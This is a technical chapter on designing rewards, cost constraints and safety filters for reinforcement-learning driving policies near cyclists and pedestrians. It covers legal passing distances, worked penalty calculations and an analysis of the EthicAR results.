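Training the pedestrians together with the car cut collisions by 30% compared with training the car alone. The improvement came as the pedestrians learned to wait when the car approached at speed, so a designer who saw only the collision count could wrongly conclude that the car had become safer.

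## Making the policy follow and pass cyclists safely

A cyclist ahead travels in the same direction as the car and may stay in its lane for minutes, whereas a pedestrian on a crossing leaves the car's path within seconds. Neither the car nor the cyclist has to give way, so the yielding rewards from the previous section don't apply. The policy has to choose whether to follow, wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, or overtake.

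Suppose the cyclist rides at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and the car overtakes at 10 m/s, pulling out 10 metres behind and returning 10 metres ahead. The pass takes about 5 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 73 metres in that time, so the overtaking car needs about 125 metres of clear road just to avoid a head-on collision. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings in which human drivers completed such passes with an average of 3.3 seconds left before they would have hit the oncoming vehicle. Keeping that margin raises the distance to about 205 metres.

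Human drivers are a poor model for how much room to leave when passing a cyclist, because a policy that copied them would also copy their close passes. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) summarises studies that put distance sensors on bicycles. These studies found that a substantial share of drivers passed closer than the recommended distance, and that average gaps were smaller in North American cities than in Europe.

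### Minimum passing distances

Traffic rules offer a firmer standard.

| Jurisdiction | Lower-speed roads | Higher-speed roads |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.5 m at up to 30 mph | More than 1.5 m (no figure) |
| Germany, Austria | 1.5 m in built-up areas | 2 m elsewhere |
| Luxembourg | 1.5 m | At least 1.5 m, and more at higher speeds |
| Belgium | 1 m in towns | 1.5 m elsewhere |
| Victoria, New South Wales, South Australia | 1 m where the limit is 60 km/h or less | 1.5 m where the limit is higher |

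According to the European Cyclists' Federation's *Road safety*, 1.5 metres is the most common passing distance in national codes. Austria's figures are in its traffic code, published by the legal database JUSLINE.

Several codes also cover roads that are too narrow for the required gap. The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* tells British drivers to wait behind the cyclist. Luxembourg Police's *1.5 meter distance when overtaking a cycle* tells drivers to abandon the manoeuvre, and ASV Bremen, a German road authority, says cars may not overtake there.

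The designer also has to measure the gap correctly. In New South Wales, according to Bicycle NSW, the gap is measured from the widest part of the bicycle or rider to the widest part of the vehicle, such as a mirror. Simulators often store the positions of road users as centre points. If a car 1.8 metres wide passes a bicycle 0.6 metres wide with 1.5 metres between their centres, the gap is 0.3 metres.

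### A penalty for passing too close

The British rule can become a penalty that applies while any part of the car is alongside the cyclist:

$$r_t = -w\,(1 + u_t^2)\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_t}{d^*}\right)$$

Here $d_t$ is the gap, $d^*$ is the required gap, $w$ is a weight, and $u_t$ is how much faster the car is than the cyclist, in metres per second. The required gap is 1.5 metres up to 30 mph (13.4 m/s). Above that, the designer has to choose how much the required gap grows with speed, because the code gives no figure.

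As with the closeness penalty near pedestrians, the squared term penalises faster passes more. The car and bicycle together are about 6.3 metres long, so at 10 m/s the car is alongside for 1.26 seconds. With $w = 0.1$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, passing with a gap of 0.4 metres loses 24 points at 10 m/s and about 38 at 13 m/s. Without the added 1, a car that matched the cyclist's speed could drive 0.4 metres away without losing any points.

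*Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers* (2024) describes a similar term for racing cars, which also applies only while the two vehicles overlap lengthways. It gives a positive reward for a wide gap. With a cyclist, this would reward the car for staying alongside, so a penalty for too small a gap is safer.

### Conflicts with lane rewards

Many reward functions penalise distance from the lane centre, and some also penalise entering the oncoming lane. Both terms encourage close passes.

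In CARE-Drive, the lane is 3 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide. Suppose the cyclist rides half a metre from the road edge. To leave a 1.5-metre gap, the car has to cross the centre line by 1.1 metres, which puts it 1.7 metres off the lane centre. If it stays just inside its lane, it is 0.6 metres off centre, but the gap shrinks to 0.4 metres. Suppose also that the pass takes 5 seconds, and that the reward deducts 0.1 points per step for each metre off centre and 0.2 points per step in the oncoming lane.

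| Pass | Off-centre penalty | Oncoming-lane penalty | Gap penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m gap | 8.5 | 10 | 0 | 18.5 |
| 0.4 m gap | 3 | 0 | 24 | 27 |

Without the gap penalty, the close pass loses 3 points and the lawful pass loses 18.5. With it, the lawful pass scores better, but the margin is so small that a modest change in any weight could reverse the order. Removing the conflict is more reliable. This means measuring the off-centre penalty from the intended passing line during an overtake, and penalising use of the oncoming lane only when the car lacks enough clear road.

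Solid centre lines need separate treatment because the rules differ. According to Which?'s *New 2022 Highway Code changes* (2022), British drivers may cross a double white line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less if the road is clear. The cyclist in the example rides at 11 mph, so the car would have to wait. *The laws*, from Victoria's Transport Accident Commission, and the South Australian Government's *Cycling Laws* allow drivers to cross solid centre lines to pass a cyclist travelling at any speed, as long as the driver has a clear view and can pass safely.

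Some designers reward overtaking directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes separate rewards for leaving the lane, passing and returning. These rewards can teach the car the sequence, but a bonus for every completed pass creates another loophole, because the car can earn it repeatedly by letting the cyclist catch up at each red light.

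### Why overtaking tempts the policy

A reward for speed encourages overtaking even without a separate bonus for it. *Multi-vehicle Platoon Overtaking Using NoisyNet Multi-Agent Deep Q-Learning Network* (2023), which is about cars passing slower cars, therefore treats its speed reward as an overtaking reward.

In one of Li and Okhrin's test scenes, built from recorded traffic, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with dense congestion in the other lane. The time to collision with the cyclist was initially 3.2 seconds. A policy trained without any limit on risk turned slightly aside, so that its projected path missed the cyclist and the time to collision became infinite. It then immediately tried to overtake, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. Their full policy, EthicAR, was trained to keep a separately measured risk below a limit, and it stayed behind the cyclist.

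Two other policies trained with the same limit, each lacking one component of EthicAR, also tried to squeeze past, so the limit alone was not enough to prevent this. The scene also does not show that EthicAR learned to leave a safe gap. The collision probability in its risk measure is zero unless the predicted outlines of the two road users overlap, so a parallel pass half a metre away adds no measured risk. The car may have stayed in its lane more because of the oncoming queue than because of the cyclist.

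The published reward explains the temptation. At each step it includes

$$0.7\left(1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{des}}|}{v_{\text{des}}}\right) + 0.1\,\Delta s$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed and $\Delta s$ is the distance covered in metres. Assume a desired speed of 10 m/s and count each 0.1-second step once. Driving at 10 m/s earns 0.8 points per step, while following the cyclist at 5 m/s earns 0.4. Over 20 seconds, following loses 80 points, more than five times the 15-point penalty for hitting the cyclist.

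That comparison assumes that the episode stops after a fixed time. If it continues until the car reaches its destination, the slower car collects rewards for more steps. At any speed up to the desired one, these two terms add up to 0.8 points per metre, so without discounting, following the cyclist earns as much as overtaking. Discounting restores the incentive to overtake, because overtaking earns the same points sooner.

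The next table gives the collision risk at which overtaking has the same average return as following for 20 seconds. The calculation treats a successful pass as immediate, ends the episode at once after a collision, and leaves out the arrival bonus and the penalty for jerky driving.

| Training set-up | Points lost by following | Break-even collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Episode stops after 20 s, no discounting | 80 | 46% |
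| Very long route, discount factor 0.99 | 35 | 36% |
| Very long route, discount factor 0.999 | 73 | 9% |
| Fixed route, no discounting | 0 | 0% |

In the first set-up, the policy gets more reward by overtaking even if four in ten attempts hit the cyclist. A collision penalty of about 800,000 points would lower the break-even risk to one in 10,000, but penalties that large cause problems in training.

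A better remedy is to lower the desired speed to the cyclist's speed whenever the car doesn't have enough clear road or width to pass lawfully. Following then earns 0.75 points per step, while driving at 10 m/s during the pass earns only 0.1. Over 20 seconds, following earns 150 points, while a successful 5-second pass and 15 seconds at full speed earn 125. Following is better for waits of up to 70 seconds. When the road clears, the desired speed returns to 10 m/s and overtaking becomes worthwhile.

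### Following without crowding the cyclist

The reward still needs a penalty for following too closely, because time to collision is infinite when the car and cyclist travel at the same speed, even if the car is 2 metres behind. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 5 m/s needs 4.6 metres to stop, so at 2 metres it would run over a cyclist who fell. CARE-Drive cites a Dutch guideline of a two-second gap, which is 10 metres at 5 m/s. A designer can penalise any gap shorter than two seconds, including while the car waits to pass.

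Following a cyclist for too long also has drawbacks. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues cite experiments in which cyclists felt more discomfort and risk when a vehicle followed them for about 20 seconds. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues showed 18 automated-vehicle specialists a car behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line and an empty oncoming lane. Only one, a legal specialist, said outright that the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake despite the line, citing the cyclist's stress, the passengers' frustration and the disruption to traffic.

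Their answers don't contradict Li and Okhrin's preference for staying behind, because the oncoming lane was full in one scene and empty in the other. A designer should test both scenes, since a policy that never overtakes would look considerate when the lane is full but over-cautious when it is empty.

### Policies trained to pass cyclists

There is little experimental evidence on learned passing. The most direct test is *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (Noronha and Oh, 2026), a study completed in 2020. Noronha and Oh first calculated a safety value for each combination of distance ahead, distance to the side and relative speed, assuming that the car responds as well as possible while the cyclist moves in the worst way the model allows. A positive value means that the car can still avoid coming within 1 metre of the cyclist.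 They then used this value as a reward for a deep Q-network, which learned to trade safety against time.

Noronha and Oh also modelled how the cyclist reacts to the car. Their model classed some physically safe situations as unsafe, such as when a car is about 2 metres away and moving more slowly than the cyclist. The gap is growing, but the car is close enough to feel threatening. They compared the policy with human drivers and with an earlier method that lacks this model, using 60 recorded encounters from Michigan.

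| Driver | Time in potentially unsafe states | Total time | Came within 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 39.0% | 253 s | 0 |
| Earlier method | 36.8% | 199 s | 0 |
| Noronha and Oh's policy | 31.6% | 233 s | 0 |

The new policy was faster than the human drivers and spent less time in states calculated to be unsafe. However, the same kind of calculation supplied the reward, so training gave the policy an advantage over the human drivers on this safety measure. Staying more than 1 metre away also doesn't show that the car left the 1.5 metres that many countries require. The encounters lasted about four seconds each on average, too short to test whether the policy would wait behind a cyclist.

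CARE-Drive tested language models that can also interpret images, without training them. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose to overtake the cyclist in 93% of runs under one prompt when its explanation could be any length, but in none when the prompt asked for only a few sentences. Because the decision changed so much with the length of the explanation, it is a weak basis for judging when a pass is safe.

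### Turning across cyclists and opening doors

Neither Noronha and Oh nor Li and Okhrin report testing a car that turns across a cyclist's path or passes a cyclist beside an opening car door, so a designer has to reason from the traffic rules in these cases.

In Britain, a driver who intends to turn left should stay behind a cyclist approaching the junction. Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code* explains that turning vehicles can force cyclists to stop or swerve. Suppose the car passes with a lawful gap, returns to its lane 10 metres ahead of the cyclist and turns, blocking the cyclist's path for 3 seconds. The cyclist would reach the blocked point in 2 seconds. The gap penalty is zero because the car is no longer alongside, and the collision penalty is also zero if the cyclist brakes in time.

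The car knows its route, so the designer can treat the approach to a planned turn as a place where the car cannot lawfully pass, and lower the desired speed there. Following the cyclist over the last 50 metres takes 10 seconds instead of 5. The reward should also penalise the car if the cyclist has to brake or swerve, which requires simulated cyclists that can brake and swerve.

The policy should leave a wider gap when it passes a cyclist who is riding beside parked cars. Luxembourg's police advise cyclists to stay a car door's width from parked cars, which puts them further into the lane. A cyclist who rides closer may have to swerve when a door opens. If the swerve is 1 metre, a car passing at 0.4 metres hits the cyclist, while one passing at 1.5 metres leaves half a metre to spare. Adding the expected swerve to $d^*$ beside parked cars would raise the required gap to 2.5 metres. The policy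 could then learn to leave that gap even in a simulator where car doors never open. A collision penalty alone would not reward the extra room there.

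## Limiting risk with a constraint instead of a penalty

In the overtaking example, the speed reward the car lost by following a cyclist for 20 seconds was more than five times the penalty for hitting them. Raising the penalty only increases the progress needed to outweigh it. *Constrained reinforcement learning* measures danger separately from the reward, as a *cost*. The designer sets a limit on the cost and trains the policy to earn as much reward as it can within that limit.

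### How a constraint works

At each step the car receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, which might be 1 whenever the car is dangerously close to someone. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many trips and $d$ is the limit.

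An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Training on reward alone favours the first, but only the second stays within the limit.

A fixed penalty of $w$ points per unit of cost would give the two policies $90 - 12w$ and $70 - 5w$ points, so the safer policy scores higher only if $w$ is above about 2.9. If the designer later doubles the reward for progress, that threshold rises to about 5.7. A weight of 4, which was high enough before, would then favour the dangerous policy, but the constraint would still rule it out. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training models that turn images and instructions into actions, replaces a fixed penalty with a constraint for this reason.

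To enforce the limit, most methods use a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which is a penalty weight that the training algorithm adjusts by itself. The policy trains on $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and after each round the algorithm compares the average cost $J_c$ with the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The dangerous policy exceeds the limit by 4, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 per round. After eight rounds it reaches 3.2, and the safer policy scores higher. That policy is 3 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.3 per round, and two rounds later the dangerous policy scores higher again. Over a long run, training uses the dangerous policy in three rounds out of seven, which brings the average cost to exactly 8.

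A real policy changes more gradually than the one in the example, but it can still break the limit repeatedly during training, even if the multiplier eventually settles. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduces this overshoot by also using the accumulated excess and its trend to update $\lambda$. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy that drives dangerously on three trips out of seven can satisfy it.

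A multiplier can also correct over-caution, because it falls whenever the cost is below the limit. The correction can be slow if the limit is tight. With a limit of 0.5 and an untrained policy whose cost is 12, $\lambda$ rises by 1.15 per round. If the car then learns to stay parked, its cost is zero and $\lambda$ falls by only 0.05 per round, so it takes 23 rounds to undo one round's rise.

Once the multiplier settles, it acts as an ordinary penalty weight, and a designer who had guessed that weight could have trained much the same policy without a constraint. A constraint helps because the designer chooses how much risk to accept, and training finds the weight.

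### Turning danger into a cost

EthicAR, the policy that stayed behind the cyclist in Li and Okhrin's test, learned under a constraint of this kind. Its cost starts from the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm formula given earlier comes from *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022). They fitted it to US crash records, so $H$ estimates the probability of at least a serious injury, and they deliberately left out personal characteristics such as age and gender.

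Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The effective collision speed is about 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. With Li and Okhrin's coefficients ($c_0 = 4.457$, $c_1 = 0.177$, and no adjustment for where the impact lands), harm is 0.059 for the pedestrian and 0.012 for the car. Even with equal weights for all road users, the pedestrian's harm counts nearly five times as much as the car's. The true ratio should be higher, because the curve gives a harm of 0.011 even at zero speed. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) instead multiplies the other party's share of the combined mass by the squared closing speed. The study covers three vehicles in a line and no pedestrians, but its formula would give a ratio of 20 to 1 here.

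Li and Okhrin combine the risks in three terms, each with a weight of 3.33. The first is the average risk across road users, and the second is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, which penalises inequality. The third is the greatest harm that a possible collision could do, however unlikely. They raise this worst-case harm to a power of at least 1 but don't state which. The table uses a power of 1 and assumes the car and the pedestrian are the only road users.

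| Situation | Average risk | Inequality | Worst case | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 20% collision probability | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.25 |
| 10 m/s, 10% collision probability | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.22 |
| 5 m/s, 20% collision probability | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.11 |

Halving the collision probability hardly changes the cost, while halving the speed more than halves it. The worst-case term therefore favors slowing down wherever a collision is possible. A higher power would weaken this effect.

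The inequality term has a fault. With two road users, where $a$ is the higher risk and $b$ the lower, the first two terms add up to

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + (a - b) = 1.5a - 0.5b$$

When the average risk and the inequality term have equal weights, as they did in the tests by Geisslinger and colleagues, the cost falls as the safer person's risk rises. Risks of 0.04 and 0.01 give a cost of 0.055, but risks of 0.05 and 0.05 give a cost of only 0.05, although both people are in more danger. A designer can prevent this, for any number of road users, by giving the inequality term no more than half the weight of the average.

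The harm coefficients also look too low for pedestrians. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) gives a widely used estimate of the probability that a pedestrian dies, based on German crash data, where $v$ is the impact speed in km/h:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{6.9 - 0.09v}}$$

At 80 km/h this is 57%, but Li and Okhrin's coefficients give only a 33% probability of a serious or worse injury, which must be at least as high as the probability of death. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for people with and without a vehicle around them. Li and Okhrin list one set of coefficients, with adjustments for side and rear impacts that suit vehicles. If they used this set for pedestrians too, their cost understates the danger of hitting someone at high speed.

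The collision probability depends on predicted paths. A neural network predicts where vehicles will go, but for pedestrians and cyclists the cost uses their recorded future paths with added noise. The cost can therefore reflect danger before a pedestrian steps off the kerb, when no real car could detect it reliably. The policy doesn't receive these paths, so it has to anticipate the danger from current positions and speeds and its memory of earlier time steps. Giving the training algorithm this extra information is a reasonable way to teach anticipation, but the costs would be less accurate if they relied on real predictions.

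The published formula may also let the policy lower its cost by planning over a shorter period, because the cost is the highest risk within the planning period and the policy chooses that period's length, up to 2 seconds. At 10 m/s, a car 15 metres from a pedestrian would hit them in 1.5 seconds, so the collision would count in a 2-second plan but not in a 1-second plan. A shorter plan collects less reward, which may prevent this. Calculating risk over a fixed period would rule it out.

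### EthicAR's results

Li and Okhrin trained their policies in a simulator that replayed 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of traffic in six US cities. Each policy trained for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of simulated driving. The policy chooses a target speed and a position across the road, and conventional software plans and follows the path. The reward still includes separate penalties for collisions.

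They then tested the policies on 75 other scenarios and measured the risk to other road users. Without any risk term, the average was 0.398 (± 0.177). Adding the cost to the reward as a fixed penalty reduced it to 0.158 (± 0.135). The constrained policies produced these results:

| Policy | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |
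| EthicAR, selfish mode | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.119 ± 0.116 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.139 ± 0.121 | 0.134 ± 0.112 |
| EthicAR without memory | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.145 ± 0.121 | 0.166 ± 0.154 |

At a limit of 0.6, EthicAR's average risk was less than half that of the policy trained with the penalty. The spreads are wide, but if they are standard deviations across the 75 scenarios, the gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of scenarios.

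It is less clear that the constraint caused the improvement. Without prioritised replay, a technique for learning from rare events, the constrained policy with a limit of 0.6 did no better than the policy with the penalty. Tightening the limit also did not reduce risk for the two policies that lacked a component of EthicAR. In training with a limit of 1.0, only the full version of EthicAR settled below it. Li and Okhrin also report only one version of the penalty, so a policy with a different penalty weight might have matched EthicAR.

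In *selfish mode*, the cost counts only the risk to the car itself. This still lowered the risk to others well below 0.398, because avoiding a collision with another vehicle protects both parties. Selfish mode should protect pedestrians much less, since hitting one at 10 m/s causes a harm of only 0.012 to the car, but the results combine all road users, so they can't show whether this happened. The results also only partly support Li and Okhrin's conclusion that protecting others makes the car itself safer, because the car's own risk was lower in the normal mode at limits of 0.6 and 0.75 but higher at 1.0 (0.031 against 0.025).

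All these figures use the risk measure that shaped the training, so they partly show that EthicAR learned to lower its own score. The main results don't include collision counts, completed trips or travel times, and a policy can lower its risk score just by driving more slowly. All the policies earned similar rewards by the end of training, which suggests that EthicAR did not give up much progress.

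A second test counted moments when the time to collision was below 2 seconds and the risk to others was above 0.25. EthicAR had three isolated cases, far fewer than the policy without a risk term, but the test measured time to collision with other vehicles. Two of the four scenes that Li and Okhrin describe in detail involve a cyclist, and none involves a pedestrian. In one of the cyclist scenes, a car turned out of a side road while EthicAR was driving beside the cyclist. EthicAR moved left to give the cyclist room and let the car in, while two of the other three policies hit the car.

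Li and Okhrin have since retitled the paper *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The new abstract reports 25–45% fewer conflicts at matched task success rates, across five training runs. Conflict counts are easier to interpret than a risk score, but the abstract doesn't define "conflict".

### Learning from rare dangerous steps

Li and Okhrin found that the cost was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes. Their training method learns from a memory of past steps, and if it drew steps at random, it would seldom see a dangerous one. *Prioritised replay* draws a step more often when the network's prediction for it was badly wrong. EthicAR predicts reward and cost separately, and its priority for a step is

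$$p = \omega_r\,|\delta_r| + \omega_c\,|\delta_c|$$

where $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the errors in the reward and cost predictions. The weights $\omega_r$ and $\omega_c$ add up to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight, up to five-sixths. Suppose both errors are 0.1 on an ordinary step, while on a dangerous step the reward error is 0.1 and the cost error is 2. The priorities are 0.1 and about 1.7, so if draws are proportional to priority, the dangerous step comes up 17 times as often.

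Like Chae and colleagues' trauma memory, these extra draws make danger look more common than it is. Prioritised replay corrects for this by reducing each step's influence in proportion to how much more often it is drawn. The correction starts partial and becomes complete as training proceeds.

*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, by Fan, Zhang and colleagues, also uses prioritised replay to deal with sparse costs. The method prioritises steps according to errors in a separate estimate of which actions are safe, and gives unsafe actions low values so that the policy avoids them. They report near-maximal safety on several driving tasks.

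### Choosing the limit

An assessor can't work out from EthicAR's limit of 0.6 how many people the car may hit. With Li and Okhrin's coefficients, a step in which the car is certain to hit a standing pedestrian at 10 m/s adds at most 0.47 to the cost. Three steps at 10 m/s, each with a 20% collision probability, add a total of 0.75. If the limit applies to the sum over a trip, as in the standard form of the constraint, a brief collision could fall within it while a near miss exceeded it. In practice, a coming collision would usually add to the cost for several steps before the impact.

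A designer could make the limit easy to interpret by setting the cost to 1 for each collision with a person and 0 otherwise. The limit would then be the tolerated collision rate, such as one per million trips. But this cost would provide little useful feedback for training. In a batch of 1,000 trips, the average cost per trip would be either zero, which lowers the multiplier, or at least a thousand times the limit, which raises it sharply. A cost based on estimated risk gives steadier feedback, but its limit is harder to interpret.

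One compromise is to apply the risk cost to recorded human driving in the same scenarios and set the limit below the human average. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest human driving as a first guide to acceptable risk, although they expect the public to demand considerably more safety from automated cars. Li, Yuan and colleagues instead calculate the limit for a motorway-merging policy from users' risk preferences. This would be a poor method near a crossing, because the passenger would be choosing how much risk the pedestrian bears.

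### Limiting risk at each moment

The standard form of constrained reinforcement learning limits average risk over a trip, so a car can offset a dangerous pass with a long quiet stretch. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection. Feasible Actor Critic, described in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), instead makes the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ depend on the situation. The multiplier could then be high beside a parked van and zero on an empty road.

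Geisslinger and colleagues limit the risk of each plan. Their planner calculates its decisions rather than learning a policy. At every step it generates many possible paths, estimates the risk to each road user, and sorts the paths into four levels of validity. It then chooses the path in the best available level with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. It uses a path above the *maximum acceptable risk* only as a last resort. In their example, the car is not allowed to make a risky pass around cyclists because it can stay behind them. If no valid path exists, the planner minimises only risk.

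Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version and one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group. Those to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower than under the selfish version, while those to the car itself were similar. But the harm to other road users in the accidents that occurred was also similar to that under the selfish version. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. A lower risk score may not mean less injury with EthicAR either.

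The cost used by Geisslinger and colleagues also includes a term that gives less weight to the risk to someone responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian breaking a traffic rule. Li and Okhrin leave this term out. It is meant to discourage people from exploiting the car's caution by running in front of it. Geisslinger and colleagues did not test it because their simulated road users don't react to the car. They acknowledge that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. The term would also reduce protection for a child who runs into the road, so a designer has good reason to omit it.

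*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) builds on this work by letting a planner assess risk from each road user's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may calculate a low risk, while the people it passed feel in danger. The same could happen when a car overtakes a cyclist.

### Ranking limits that conflict

A policy with several limits may face situations where it can't satisfy them all. Suppose it must not brake harder than 3 m/s², for comfort, and must not hit anyone. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car at 10 m/s, stopping in time requires at least 4.2 m/s² even with an instant response. When no policy can satisfy both limits, ordinary multipliers for both keep rising, and the compromise depends on how fast each multiplier grows.

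*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) handles limits that cannot all be met by ranking them. Its method satisfies the most important limit first and breaks the others by as little as possible. In a test with a simple simulated car that learned from demonstrations, the top-ranked limit was a safe distance from pedestrians and the second was maximum acceleration. The policy hit no pedestrians and exceeded the acceleration limit by as little as possible. A policy with only the acceleration limit hit more pedestrians than the driver it had learned from, because it could not brake hard enough.

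Ranking differs from a large collision penalty because no amount of comfort can compensate for breaking the pedestrian limit. It also differs from social value orientation, which trades the pedestrian's interests against the car's. The designer still has to set the top limit carefully. If it forbids all risk to pedestrians, the car can satisfy it only by staying parked, and the lower-ranked goals cannot override it.

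### Correcting actions with a safety filter

A *safety filter* checks each action the policy chooses and changes it if necessary. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a filter that looks for the action closest to the policy's choice among those whose predicted cost is within a limit. Suppose the policy wants to accelerate at 1 m/s², the cost limit is 0.2, and the predicted cost is $0.3 + 0.1a$, where $a$ is the acceleration. The filter then brakes at 1 m/s², which lowers the predicted cost to 0.2. Because this filter learns to predict cost from data, it can allow a dangerous action if its prediction is wrong.

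Other filters use a fixed rule. One exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a safety margin $h$ that may shrink by only a set fraction $\eta$ at each step:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1 - \eta)\,h_t$$

If the margin $h$ is the distance to a pedestrian minus a 2-metre buffer and $\eta$ is 0.2, a 5-metre margin may shrink to 4 metres in the next step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car may approach at 10 m/s. To keep following the rule, it would then have to brake at about 20 m/s², which an ordinary car can't do. With $\eta = 0.05$, the filter would start slowing a car travelling at 10 m/s when the margin was 20 metres, and the braking would peak at about 5 m/s². The designer therefore has to choose an $\eta$ low enough for the car's brakes. The rule also offers no protection for a hidden pedestrian unless the margin accounts for the places where someone could step out.

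A rule-based system can also serve as a fallback. In Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg's study, a learned policy controls the braking of the middle vehicle of three when the first makes an emergency stop. Combining the policy with an earlier method that calculates a constant braking force was more reliable than using the policy alone.

A policy trained with the filter switched on can learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose the policy accelerates towards a pedestrian, the filter brakes, and nobody gets hurt. If the training algorithm records acceleration as the action, the policy learns to treat accelerating towards pedestrians as safe. The algorithm should record the braking that the car carried out. Even then, the policy may never learn to slow down by itself, because the filter always does so first. A small penalty for each correction encourages the policy to slow down without the filter, and testing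 it in simulation with the filter switched off shows how much it still depends on the filter.

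## Learning the reward from people or from vision-language models

The penalties, limits and filters described so far all require someone to write a formula for good driving, but courtesy and caution are easier to recognise than to define. For example, Wang, Dogar and Markkula's penalty for not yielding also applies when a person beside the crossing is only chatting, a mistake few people watching the scene would make. A designer can instead learn the reward from recordings of road users, from people who compare or demonstrate driving, or from a model that compares camera images with a written description.

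### Inferring a reward from recorded encounters

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. It needs the position and speed of each road user at every time step, and usually a list of features that might matter, such as the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of these features:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(s,a)$$

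Here $\varphi_i$ is the value of feature $i$ when a road user takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the algorithm has to find the weights $w_i$. The widely used maximum-entropy method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher return $G$. For a driver who can either yield or drive on, it assumes

$$\frac{P(\text{yield})}{P(\text{drive on})} = e^{\,G_{\text{yield}} - G_{\text{drive on}}}$$

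If 80 out of 100 recorded drivers yield, the best-fitting reward is about 1.4 points higher for yielding than for driving on, because $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.4$.

Orfanou, Toettel and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Automated Vehicle's Driving Policy in the Vicinity of Pedestrians*, applied this method to a virtual-reality experiment in Karlsruhe. A person wearing a headset tried to cross a road while a simulated car approached, driven by either another person or an automated system. The recovered weights favoured low car speeds, large distances from the pedestrian, and a large difference between the car's speed and the pedestrian's. Orfanou and colleagues interpret the last preference as a reluctance to brake as hard as possible.

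The two speed weights are hard to use in a reward. The boundary between low and high was 10.6 for the car's speed and 10.5 for the speed difference, in the same units, so a slow car almost never has a large speed difference from a pedestrian. The weights therefore favor opposite behavior, and their effects are hard to separate in the data. The car was also moving at about 2 km/h or less in half of the recorded steps, so part of the apparent preference for low speed may only reflect time spent waiting. The study did not test how well the reward predicted new encounters.

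The features that matter to people also depend on the location. In *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards from real encounters. At designated crossings, the important features included pauses by the pedestrian, changes in acceleration and time gaps. Elsewhere, distances and eye contact mattered more. A reward learned at designated crossings may therefore be wrong at other locations, and a reward that depends on eye contact is of little use to a policy that can't detect where people are looking.

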